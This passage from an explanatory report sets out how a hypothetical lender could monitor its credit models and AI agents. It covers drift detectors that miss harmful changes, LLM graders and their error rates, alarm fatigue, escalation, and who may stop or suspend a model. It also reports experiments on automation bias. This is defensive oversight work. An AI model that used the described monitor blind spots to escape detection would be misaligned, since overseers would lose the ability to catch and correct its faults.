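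Refused applicants never produce a repayment record, so the lender cannot find out by waiting whether they would have repaid. It could approve a small random share of the people its model would refuse and see how many repay. If the model refuses 2,000 people a day, lending to 1% of them would supply 20 outcomes a day. The lender would lose money on some of these loans and would still wait a year for the results. Its reviewers can judge refused applications much sooner, but they too can only predict whether an applicant would repay.

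An intervention can also hide the error it prevents, or make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose the lender's model correctly predicts that 40 of the 100 borrowers it flags will default if nobody acts. Staff call all 100 and agree easier payments, and only 20 default. Anyone who compares the prediction with the outcome will conclude that the model overstated the risk by a factor of two. If developers then retrain the model on these records, it will give such borrowers lower risk scores, staff will stop calling them and defaults will rise. Hospital alerts that prompt treatment pose the same problem.

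To avoid this mistake, the lender has to record which borrowers its staff called and analyse them separately. It could also choose a small random group not to call and use it for comparison. Withholding a payment reminder may be acceptable, but a hospital could hardly withhold treatment from patients its model had flagged.

### Detecting harm without labels

Researchers have tried to detect harmful changes from inputs and predictions alone. Solozobov tested four such measures, two of them stability indices, on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and compared each later year with that baseline. The index for the inputs was 0.506 in 2009, twice the usual threshold for a substantial change. It rose to 1.001 in 2010, while the default rate stayed at 13%. The combined alarm was at its most severe level every year from 2011 to 2018.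 Borrowers and lending standards did change greatly, and the default rate reached 27% in 2017, but a constant alarm can't help anyone decide when to act. Solozobov calls the design a stress test, since lenders normally update their models more often.

He then reversed the repayment outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans without changing the inputs. None of the four measures changed. This was certain in advance because none of them uses outcomes, so the test only checked that the software worked. If the mix of inputs stays the same, so does anything calculated only from inputs, even if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. At the invented lender, higher interest rates could make the same kinds of applicant default twice as often, and no label-free monitor would react until the mix of applicants began to change.

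Within that limit, newer methods try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan train a second model to predict where the first is likely to be wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the share of new cases that the second model marks as likely errors rises significantly. Its false-alarm guarantee requires that cases the second model marks wrongly be no more common in use than they were in testing. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

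In experiments with artificial changes, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers also tested it on American census data. They trained models on one state's data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. There the method detected 48% of harmful changes, with about 2% false alarms. The average alarm came about 430 records after the change, which would be a couple of hours at the invented lender. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed changes may have been trivial.

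Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method, D3M, creates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and measures how far their answers differ from the original's. If they differ more than they almost ever did on normal data, the monitor raises an alarm. The method assumes that the versions will disagree more on inputs where the model performs badly. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three changes known to harm accuracy:

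| Test data | Detected with 10 cases | With 20 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results had a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points between runs, so the drop from 38% to 25% may be noise. An older method, Detectron, did better on the photographs with 20 or 50 cases, but not with 10. However, it needs the original training data, which a hospital might not be allowed to keep, and has to retrain models while the system is in use.

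*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, without current labels, how well a model is performing and how much performance fixing each detected problem would recover. At the hypothetical lender, such an estimate could help engineers decide whether to repair supplier B's data feed before retraining the model.

### Known changes that monitors missed

The photographs are a good test of ordinary drift detection because researchers assembled the new set in almost the same way as the old one, yet models were less accurate on it. With 50 cases, five of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared with D3M detected the change between 4% and 12% of the time. The tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so these methods did about as well as an alarm that went off at random 10% of the time.

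*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 appeared. The researchers knew that the data had changed because the earlier images contained no cases of the disease. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-rays, Kore and colleagues found that drift signals from the images and the model's outputs could react differently from the model's overall performance. A hospital could therefore miss a change in its patients if it tracked only overall accuracy, or raise an alarm about a model that still worked if it tracked only the images.

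Later work has tended to combine signals. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* describes one project that used several monitors together to check a model that detects bleeding in the brain. It also describes another in which real changes were easier to identify using a model's internal representation of each image along with its outputs. When the signals disagree, staff still have to work out what has changed and whether it justifies action.

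A few labels can help more than a more advanced label-free method. In an image-recognition test by Zhang and colleagues, the error rate passed the agreed limit at step 600. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm during the test, but one with a single correct label per step raised one at about step 800. The lender's 50 daily checks are therefore worth keeping even if it buys the best drift detector available.

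### A language model as grader

Borrowers eventually repay or default, but no later event shows whether a language model summarized a payslip accurately. People can check only a few such outputs, so many teams have a second model grade the first model's outputs. The grader misses some bad outputs and wrongly flags some good ones, and firms can measure both kinds of error only by comparing its grades with grades given by people.

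Suppose the invented lender's income-checking agent misreads 2% of payslips. Its grader catches 80% of the misreadings and wrongly flags 5% of the correct readings. Out of 1,000 payslips, the agent misreads 20, and the grader flags 16 of them. The grader also flags 49 of the 980 correct readings. The lender would see 65 flags and estimate a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true figure. If the agent's real failure rate doubled to 4%, the grader would flag 32 misreadings and 48 correct readings, and the estimate would rise by less than a quarter, to 8.0%.

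The lender can correct the estimate if it knows the grader's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the original agent this gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the 5% false-flag rate. If the provider updated the grader and that rate fell to 4%, the lender would see 5.5% of readings flagged and, still using 5% in the formula, calculate a failure rate of 0.7%. Staff might measure the false-flag rate by checking the grader's verdicts on 200 correct readings, but their estimate would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the failure rate they want to know.

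Zhang and colleagues use a correction that is right on average however poor the grader is. The grader marks a large number of answers, and people mark a small random sample that the grader also marks. The monitor takes the grader's estimate from the large set and adds the human estimate minus the grader's estimate on the small sample. If the grader flags 6.5% of both sets and people flag 2% of the small sample, the corrected estimate is 6.5% + (2% − 6.5%) = 2%.

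A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. With the error rates above, relying fully on the grader would give a corrected estimate with about 2.6 times the variance of one based on human marks alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the grader a weight, which the monitor adjusts according to how well the grader's past marks matched human marks. In the lender's case, the best weight would be about a quarter, and the grader would reduce the number of human checks by about 18%.

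Stronger graders let a monitor raise the alarm sooner. In a question-answering test, Zhang and colleagues gave a small language model harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Each step provided one human-marked answer and 15 unmarked ones. The alarm came at about step 530 with human marks alone, at step 509 with the weakest of five graders, and at step 450 with the strongest. By default, their experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, which many risk teams would find too high. A lower allowance would lengthen all these delays.

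### False alarms across 300 models

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one measure can overwhelm a firm with many models. If the invented lender checks 20 measures on each of its 300 models every day, it makes 6,000 daily checks, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 60 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 30 hours, or the full working day of about four people. The alarms would also tend to come in groups, because a public holiday or a late data file can disturb many measures at once.

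If one model a week developed a fault that set off five measures, staff would receive five genuine alarms and 420 false ones, so real faults would be hard to find. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners already complain of alert fatigue, which they link to badly set thresholds and to statistical tests that give too many alarms.

The lender could reduce the false alarms to one a day by setting the false-alarm rate for each check at one in 6,000, but a stricter test needs more evidence. To detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4% with 80% power, reviewers have to review 391 decisions at a 5% false-alarm rate, 602 at 1% and about 1,110 at one in 6,000. At 50 decisions a day, reviewing 1,110 would take 22 days, and the credit model would make about 2,200 extra wrong decisions in that time.

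The lender could keep the 1% rate for the ten models that can do the most harm and set a rate of 0.05% for the other 290. This would produce two false alarms a day from the first group and about three from the second, few enough for staff to investigate properly. Detection would be slower only for the models where a delay does the least harm.

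## Who is told and who may stop a model

Even five alarms a day are useful only if someone answers them. Companies that run large online services have published detailed procedures for doing so. These procedures were written for outages, not for models that give wrong answers, but a risk function can borrow much of their design.

### From an alarm to a named person

Most procedures start by grading the problem. *Severity Levels*, from the alerting-software company PagerDuty, sets out a five-level scale. SEV-1 is a critical problem that calls for a public notice and executives' attention, and SEV-5 is a cosmetic bug that gets a ticket. Staff who can't decide between two levels choose the higher one and review the choice afterwards.

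PagerDuty also counts damage to its own monitoring for major incidents as a SEV-2. The hypothetical lender should copy this rule, because a broken monitor raises no alarms and so makes a faulty model look healthy. An invented scale for the lender might be:

| Level | Evidence | Who hears of it | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model is causing serious harm, such as an agent sending wrong payments | Duty risk officer, model owner, chief risk officer | 15 minutes, day or night |
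| 2 | The error rate is probably above the 3% limit, or monitoring has failed | Duty risk officer, model owner | One working hour |
| 3 | Inputs have changed, with no sign of extra errors | Model owner | One working day |
| 4 | A chart or report contains a mistake | Monitoring team | One week |

The time limits depend on how fast harm builds up. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, the company's engineers typically have five minutes to respond to problems with services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The lender's faulty credit model makes about four extra wrong decisions an hour, so an hour's wait is tolerable, but an agent that sends payments could empty an account in that time.

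Each problem also needs one owner. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, requires in its *Incident Management* procedure that an incident have exactly one owner at a time. Only the owner can declare the incident resolved. The owner may hand it to someone else but can't leave it without an owner.

GitLab's *On-Call Processes and Policies* distinguishes people who are on call from "best effort" groups, whose members receive alerts but have no duty to answer them. The lender would have the same problem if its monitor sent alarms to a shared mailbox, because everyone who saw an alarm could assume that a colleague was dealing with it.

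People on call sometimes don't answer, so software should automatically pass the alarm to someone else. At GitLab, an engineer has 15 minutes to acknowledge an alert. For customer emergencies, an unanswered alert goes to a support manager after 10 minutes and to senior support leaders in three regions after another five. GitLab recommends at least four people per region for round-the-clock cover but fewer than 12, because people who are rarely on duty may forget their shifts.

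A small risk team can't staff such a rota, and even on a long escalation path, the last person might not answer. The lender therefore needs a default action. For example, if nobody has answered a level 1 alarm after 30 minutes, software could send the affected cases to a holding queue until someone does.

### How many alarms one person can handle

Oil, gas and chemical plants have decades of experience with operators who receive too many alarms. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide from Siemens, which sells control systems, concludes that a plant should remove any alarm to which nobody needs to respond. It also reproduces the standard's targets, which say that an average of six alarms an hour for each operator is very likely to be acceptable and that 12 is the most an operator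 can manage.

That standard is misleading for the invented lender, because its analysts need half an hour for each alarm. The target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator takes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover, according to IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). The lender's 60 false alarms a day come to 7.5 an hour over an eight-hour day, which would be tolerable by the standard, but one analyst can investigate only 16 in a day.

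Real faults take much longer. Google has found that handling an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a review, so it allows at most two per 12-hour shift. An analyst at the lender who found one real fault in the morning would have little time for the day's other alarms.

Operators who receive too many alarms start to ignore them. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes the gas plant at Longford in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which averaged 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. Longford was not unusual, as the Energy Institute compares a recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 900 to 2,000 across several industries. Publishing a target has therefore not been enough to keep the numbers down.

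Plants usually begin by repairing the few alarms that go off most often. In one petrochemical plant the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a set time and then restores it automatically. If the lender runs a campaign aimed at students, an analyst could shelve the alarm for falling incomes until the campaign ends.

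Google groups related alerts so that each incident produces about one alert. At the lender, a late data file that disturbs 40 measures should produce a single alarm about the file. Repairs and grouping will not remove false alarms that arise by chance, so the lender still needs stricter thresholds for most of its models.

### What the board sees

A board can't read every alarm from 300 models, so someone has to summarise them. An average would hide almost any fault. If all 300 models normally had an error rate of 2% and the credit model's rate doubled, the average would rise to only 2.007%. A coloured chart can also hide the fault if it summarises 299 green models and one red one as green.

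The lender's board report should instead list every model outside its limit, with the number of days it has been there, the number of customers affected and the name of the person dealing with it. It should also give the number of models with no working monitor and list every case in which a manager refused a request to restrict a model. GitLab uses a simple format to update its chief technology officer on the most severe incidents, with headings for the problem, its impact, its causes and the response.

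Several minor signals can also point to a serious problem when taken together. When minor incidents recur at GitLab and require weekend work, staff combine them into a single incident of the second-highest severity. The lender could group signals by likely cause. Suppose ten models that all use supplier B's data each have an error rate of 2.5%, below the 3% limit. None would reach the board individually, but together they suggest that the supplier has a problem.

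### What a right to intervene contains

GitLab lets the engineer on call block any user account "without requiring further permission" during an incident of either of the two highest severities, once it is clear that the problem affects users widely. The engineer must leave a note on the account that gives the reason and links to the incident. Afterwards, someone must either report the user for abuse or explain the temporary block to them.

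This short rule specifies who may act, when, what they may do and what they must record. It concerns single accounts, which are easy to restore. A right to stop a model that decides 5,000 applications a day needs more detail. The lender's could have ten parts:

| Part | Invented wording for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Holder | The duty risk officer, or the deputy if the officer does not answer within 30 minutes |
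| Trigger | A level 1 or level 2 alarm, or five wrong decisions among 50 from one data supplier |
| Permitted action | Add human review, limit volume, exclude a group of applications, restore an earlier version or suspend the model |
| Scope | Applications without a final decision, and approved loans that the lender has not yet paid out |
| Time limit | The officer acts within four hours or records why not; the chief risk officer reviews any restriction within two working days |
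| Technical access | A switch that the officer can operate without an engineer |
| Reversal | Only the chief risk officer may lift a restriction, in writing and with evidence that the fault is gone |
| Fallback | The previous version for loans up to €5,000 if tests show that it is free of the fault; staff decide the rest |
| Duty to report | The officer tells the head of lending at once and files a written reason the same day |
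| Protection | Nobody may penalise the officer for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary |

The power to stop a model should belong to a person who can act at once. If a hospital let only a committee that met monthly withdraw a diagnostic tool, a faulty tool would stay in use for about 15 days on average before the next meeting. Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that accountability spread across a committee tends to stall when speed matters most. A committee may still be the right body to decide whether a model should return to use.

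Under the time limit in the invented wording, a restriction that nobody reviews continues until the chief risk officer lifts it. If restrictions expired automatically, a manager who wanted the model back could delay the review. Continuing the restriction protects applicants from a faulty model, but it could also prolong a needless restriction, so the review needs its own deadline.

Technical access usually depends on several departments. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, distinguishes the point where a system decides whether an action may proceed from the point where it enforces that decision. According to the article, many firms can score the risk of an action but have nothing in the live system that can interrupt the action. The article also warns that usually no single team owns this layer. It proposes that security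 staff set the thresholds, platform engineers build the controls and application teams connect their systems to them. This division would suit the lender if the risk function took the place of the security staff.

The protection clause may matter most in determining whether anyone uses the switch. An officer who stops a healthy model causes visible delays and angry calls from the lending department, while one who waits for more evidence may never have to explain the wait. Google reviews incidents by studying events rather than blaming individuals, and its *On-Call* describes psychological safety as vital for people on duty. The lender could support its clause by recording decisions not to intervene, so that officers have to justify waiting as well as acting.

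### From closer review to retirement

Partial measures are easier to use than a full shutdown while the evidence is weak, so the officer's right should cover a range of actions:

| Action | What it would mean at the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More human review | Reviewers check 150 decisions a day instead of 50 | Corrects few errors directly |
| Throttling | The model decides only 1,000 applications a day | The other 4,000 applicants wait or need staff |
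| Excluding a segment | Staff decide all applications that use supplier B's data | Works only if the fault lies in that segment |
| Returning to an earlier version | Last month's model replaces the current one | Fails if the fault is in the data |
| Shadow running | The model scores applications, but nobody uses its scores | Another process must make the decisions |
| Shutdown | The model stops, and the fallback takes over | Costly if the model was healthy |
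| Retirement | The lender removes the model for good | Other models may depend on its output |

More human review mainly provides earlier evidence of a fault. With 150 checks a day, reviewers would need three days instead of eight to complete the 391 checks required to detect the rise in errors. But they would find only about six of the faulty model's 200 wrong decisions, and the rest would still go out.

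Rolling back to an earlier version is often the quickest way to fix a bad release, but the option may not last. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, describe a hypothetical service at Google that develops a fault. Engineers misjudge the cause, and the fix they release on day 16 fails. By then, rolling back is impractical because it would undo two weeks of daily releases. The lender should keep its last approved model ready to run and check that it still accepts current data.

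Shadow running is most useful before a repaired model returns to service. Staff can compare the model's scores with the fallback's decisions for a few weeks while applicants face no risk from it. Retirement needs more preparation than shutdown because the lender has to find everything that uses the model's scores and keep the model file and logs to answer later complaints.

Agents allow finer restrictions. The ISACA article suggests hiding sensitive fields, limiting which documents an agent can retrieve and removing its permission to use certain tools. The lender's income-checking agent could keep reading payslips after losing access to supplier B's service.

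### Whether software or a person should act

Software can stop a model within a second of an alarm, but it will also act on false alarms. At the hypothetical lender, 20 independent checks a day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm for a healthy model on 18% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰). A rule that shut down a model after any alarm would stop the healthy model on all of those days.

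Automatic action makes sense when the fault is unmistakable, the harm is fast and the action is easy to undo. A cap on an agent's payments meets all three conditions. So does the ISACA article's main example, blocking a summary that would draw on documents the user has no permission to read. A person who reviewed the log the next morning would be too late to prevent the disclosure.

When the credit model's error rate rises gradually, by contrast, someone has to judge whether the economy has changed, the reviewers have become stricter or the model has a fault. In the few hours this takes, the model makes perhaps 15 or 20 extra errors. Software could still take a small step at once, such as sending supplier B's applicants to staff, and leave the officer to confirm, extend or cancel it within four hours.

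The ISACA article also notes that controls that intervene too readily make a system less useful and lose users' trust, while weak ones amount to review after the fact. It adds that a firm has to decide what happens when the controls fail. At the lender, an agent that can't reach the program that checks its payments should probably stop paying, but the credit model could keep running for a while if its drift monitor is the only thing down.

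### What each day of delay costs

A fault passes through several stages before anyone removes it. Suppose these are the delays at the invented lender, where the faulty model makes 100 extra wrong decisions a day:

| Stage | Delay | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers detect the rise | 8 days | 800 |
| The alarm reaches someone who can judge it | 4 days | 400 |
| Managers decide what to do | 5 days | 500 |
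| Engineers act | 1 day | 100 |
| Total | 18 days | 1,800 |

If the risk officer had standing authority to suspend the model and used it as soon as the alarm arrived, the five days spent deciding would disappear and the total would fall to 1,300 extra wrong decisions. If software also sent the alarm straight to the officer, the total would fall to about 900. Neither change requires better statistics. Even a monitor that detected the fault immediately would leave 1,000 extra wrong decisions if the lender changed nothing else.

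An officer with standing authority to stop a model without a long discussion will sometimes stop a healthy one. Suppose each extra wrong decision costs €400 and the fallback costs an additional €30,000 a day. Removing the five-day delay saves €200,000 per fault, enough to pay for six needless one-day suspensions.

### How sure the officer has to be

The same figures show when a suspension pays. The faulty model's extra errors cost €40,000 a day. Suspending the model costs €30,000 a day whether or not it has a fault, but saves the €40,000 only if it does. If p is the probability of a fault, and the fallback makes no more errors than a healthy model, suspension pays when:

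p × €40,000 > €30,000

The officer should therefore suspend the model once a fault is more than 75% likely. An alarm alone may not make it that likely. The reviewers' test detects 80% of real rises and gives a false alarm in 5% of periods without one. Suppose one in ten periods contains a real rise. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 would contain a rise and 80 of those would produce an alarm, while the other 900 would produce 45 false alarms. Only 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64%, would be genuine.

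At 64%, a full suspension doesn't yet pay, but a smaller step might. Sending only supplier B's applicants, a tenth of the total, to the fallback might cost €3,000 a day. If all the extra errors came from that supplier, this would save the full €40,000, so it would pay once the probability of a fault at supplier B exceeded 7.5%. Even if the officer gave supplier B only an even chance of being the source of any fault, that probability would be 32%, more than four times the threshold.

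The result depends heavily on whose losses the lender counts. A wrongly refused applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs the lender nothing. If the lender ignored such losses and put the cost of the extra errors at €25,000 a day, suspending the model would never pay, even if the fault were certain. The board should therefore agree on these costs and the error limit in advance.

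### Google's error budgets

Some software teams agree in advance how many errors are too many and what happens when they exceed that number. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template that Google published, uses a fictional game service as its example. The service has a target of 99.9% successful requests, so its error budget is 0.1%. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail on 1,000 of them.

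Once the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service meets its target again. Anyone who disputes the calculation or the required action can take the matter to the chief technology officer. Thurgood presents the freeze as permission to focus on reliability, not as a punishment, and says that changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

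A freeze on releases would help less with a model that has drifted, because the model can get worse without anyone changing it. The invented lender could keep the budget but, once it is used up, move applications to the fallback instead of freezing releases. A 3% limit would allow 4,200 wrong decisions among the 140,000 that the credit model makes in four weeks. A healthy model makes 2,800, and the fault adds 100 a day, so the fault would use up the remaining 1,400 in 14 days. The lender would have to estimate the number of errors from its reviewers' sample, whereas a web service can count most of its failed requests directly.

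The same method can be slow when a fault is mild. Tipton and Bramley apply a policy with four thresholds to a service that starts to fail on 0.15% of requests, against a limit of 0.1%:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | The engineer on call receives a ticket |
| 7 | Reliability engineers ask the developers for help |
| 20 | Reliability engineers stop releases |
| 60 | They ask executives to assign more developers |

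Google's staff also leave room for judgement. In another of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, an outage exhausts the 30-day budget, but releases continue because engineers know the cause and think it unlikely to recur. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that a month-long freeze after one bad day may be unacceptable in practice, and recommends at least slowing releases sharply. Such exceptions are sensible, but managers under pressure may argue for them, so the lender should write down who is allowed to grant them.

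### Models that belong to a vendor

A firm that rents a model may be unable to turn it off. Duffus and May of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, point out that a named owner inside a bank has no real authority over a vendor's system unless the contract grants it. They say that older software contracts typically lack such a term. They recommend four other terms: prompt notice of incidents, a view of the model and the data behind it, a duty to pass on complaints that suggest a fault, and notice when the vendor changes the model.

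How much the lender depends on the contract varies with the model's place in the process. If the lender sends each application to a vendor's credit model and receives a score, it can stop sending them without the vendor's consent, though it needs its own switch and a fallback. If a vendor's AI phones borrowers who have missed payments, the lender can't stop the calls by closing a connection on its side. Duffus and May use debt collection as their main example because the customers are often in distress and have little protection.

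For such a system, the lender would want the contract to name someone who can halt the calls at any hour, set a time limit for doing so, and require the vendor to join an annual test. It would also want the right to suspend the service without paying a penalty, and to keep using the previous version for a few months after an update. A small lender may not be able to get all this from a large vendor, in which case it could restrict the vendor's model to work that its own staff could take over the same day.

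### Commitments that their author can revise

Developers of the most advanced AI models have policies on when they would pause their own work. Anthropic had pledged not to continue development without adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

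There is a serious argument for such a condition, because a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the developer most, which is also when the developer has most reason to rewrite it. Outsiders who relied on the earlier pledge had no right of their own to intervene, because the company that made it could also change it.

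The lender's risk officer is in a similar position, since the board that granted the right to suspend the credit model can withdraw that right. The board can't bind itself completely, but it could make a hasty change harder. For example, it might require 60 days' notice, tell its supervisor about any change and rule that no change applies to an incident already under way.

### Measuring the real time to stop

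A firm can find out how long a shutdown takes only by trying one. Tipton and Bramley recommend "war-gaming" an escalation policy with hypothetical cases to expose unclear wording. Google's annual exercise, which lasts several days, includes practical tests of its systems because discussion alone won't reveal problems such as an expired password. Its engineers also practise between incidents, because people who rarely deal with a live system lose touch with it and may become overconfident or too hesitant. Morgan proposes testing whether escalation triggers work and whether people intervene when a model exceeds its risk threshold.

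The hypothetical lender could use the real switch but apply it to only 1% of applications, so that a drill delays about 50 applicants a day and not 5,000. The duty officer would know that drills happen but not when. One might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The monitor raises a test alarm at level 2 |
| 10:30 | The duty officer has not answered, so software alerts the deputy |
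| 10:37 | The deputy answers |
| 11:40 | The deputy decides to suspend the model |
| 11:45 | The switch rejects the deputy's expired account |
| 14:10 | An engineer restores access, and the model stops |
| 15:30 | The last refusal letter from before the stop leaves the mail queue |

The deputy decided within 100 minutes of the alarm, but applicants kept receiving the model's decisions for almost four hours after that. If the lender had timed only the decision, it would have missed the expired account and the letters in the queue. It should renew the deputy's access, add the mail queue to the switch and find out why the duty officer didn't answer. It should also time the return to normal service, since staff may hesitate to stop a model if they doubt they can restart it. The next drill could be on a Saturday night.

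## Experiments on people who supervise models

Drills can show how quickly a deputy stops a model after an alarm. To study how well people recognise a model's mistakes, which drills can't show, researchers give participants a model's recommendations, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they correct. Participants are free to disagree with the model and usually have the information they need, so a lack of authority or telemetry can't explain most of their failures.

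Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as a reviewer at the invented lender would do by confirming a refusal after seeing a payslip that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as the reviewer would do by never opening the payslip because the system had raised no warning.

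### How to score a supervisor

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the supervisor's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is the supervisor's willingness to intervene, which depends on how much evidence they want before acting.

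Suppose two supervisors at the hypothetical lender each check 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong, and each override 50:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Hits, among 40 wrong decisions | 35 (87.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| False alarms, among 960 right decisions | 15 (1.6%) | 48 (5%) |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 20 | 86 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.3 | 0 |

Supervisor A halves the number of wrong decisions, while supervisor B more than doubles it. B would have done equally well by choosing 50 decisions at random. The usual measure of sensitivity is

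d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. B's two rates are equal, so d′ is zero.

If supervisor A demanded stronger evidence before intervening, A might catch only 23 of the wrong decisions and reverse only one correct decision. Sensitivity would still be about 3.3, and only A's willingness to intervene would have fallen. A manager who tells reviewers to be more careful may likewise change their willingness to intervene without making them better at recognising errors. To tell whether reviewers have become better at recognising errors or only more or less willing to intervene, the lender has to know the right answers to some of the cases they review, for instance by planting errors.

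### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
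|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of its ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, and their 30% error rate was probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The figures therefore can't predict how many errors radiologists would miss at work.

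*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

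Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing each participant's group. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

No group in the trial worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did have a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support made their decisions significantly less accurate than the baseline.

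In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

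When CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was right, the physician kept that answer in 31 of 48 cases. The citations seemed to matter a great deal. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the study did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Every physician also saw CORA's answer on a second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question.

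### Recommendations that discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a model that treats groups differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an online experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants came from 528 people who had earlier added numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose people who had solved more sums or repaid more money.

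About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The models still influenced the results. Without AI, participants favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair model did not remove bias over nationality.

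Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a model even when it would help. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Like supervisor B, they overrode many recommendations without removing the fault.

The experiment cannot show how staff would behave if correcting discrimination were their job, because the payments rewarded productive choices, not fair ones. Participants also made too few choices to see the model's pattern for themselves. The 13 who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for more guidance on when to override the model.

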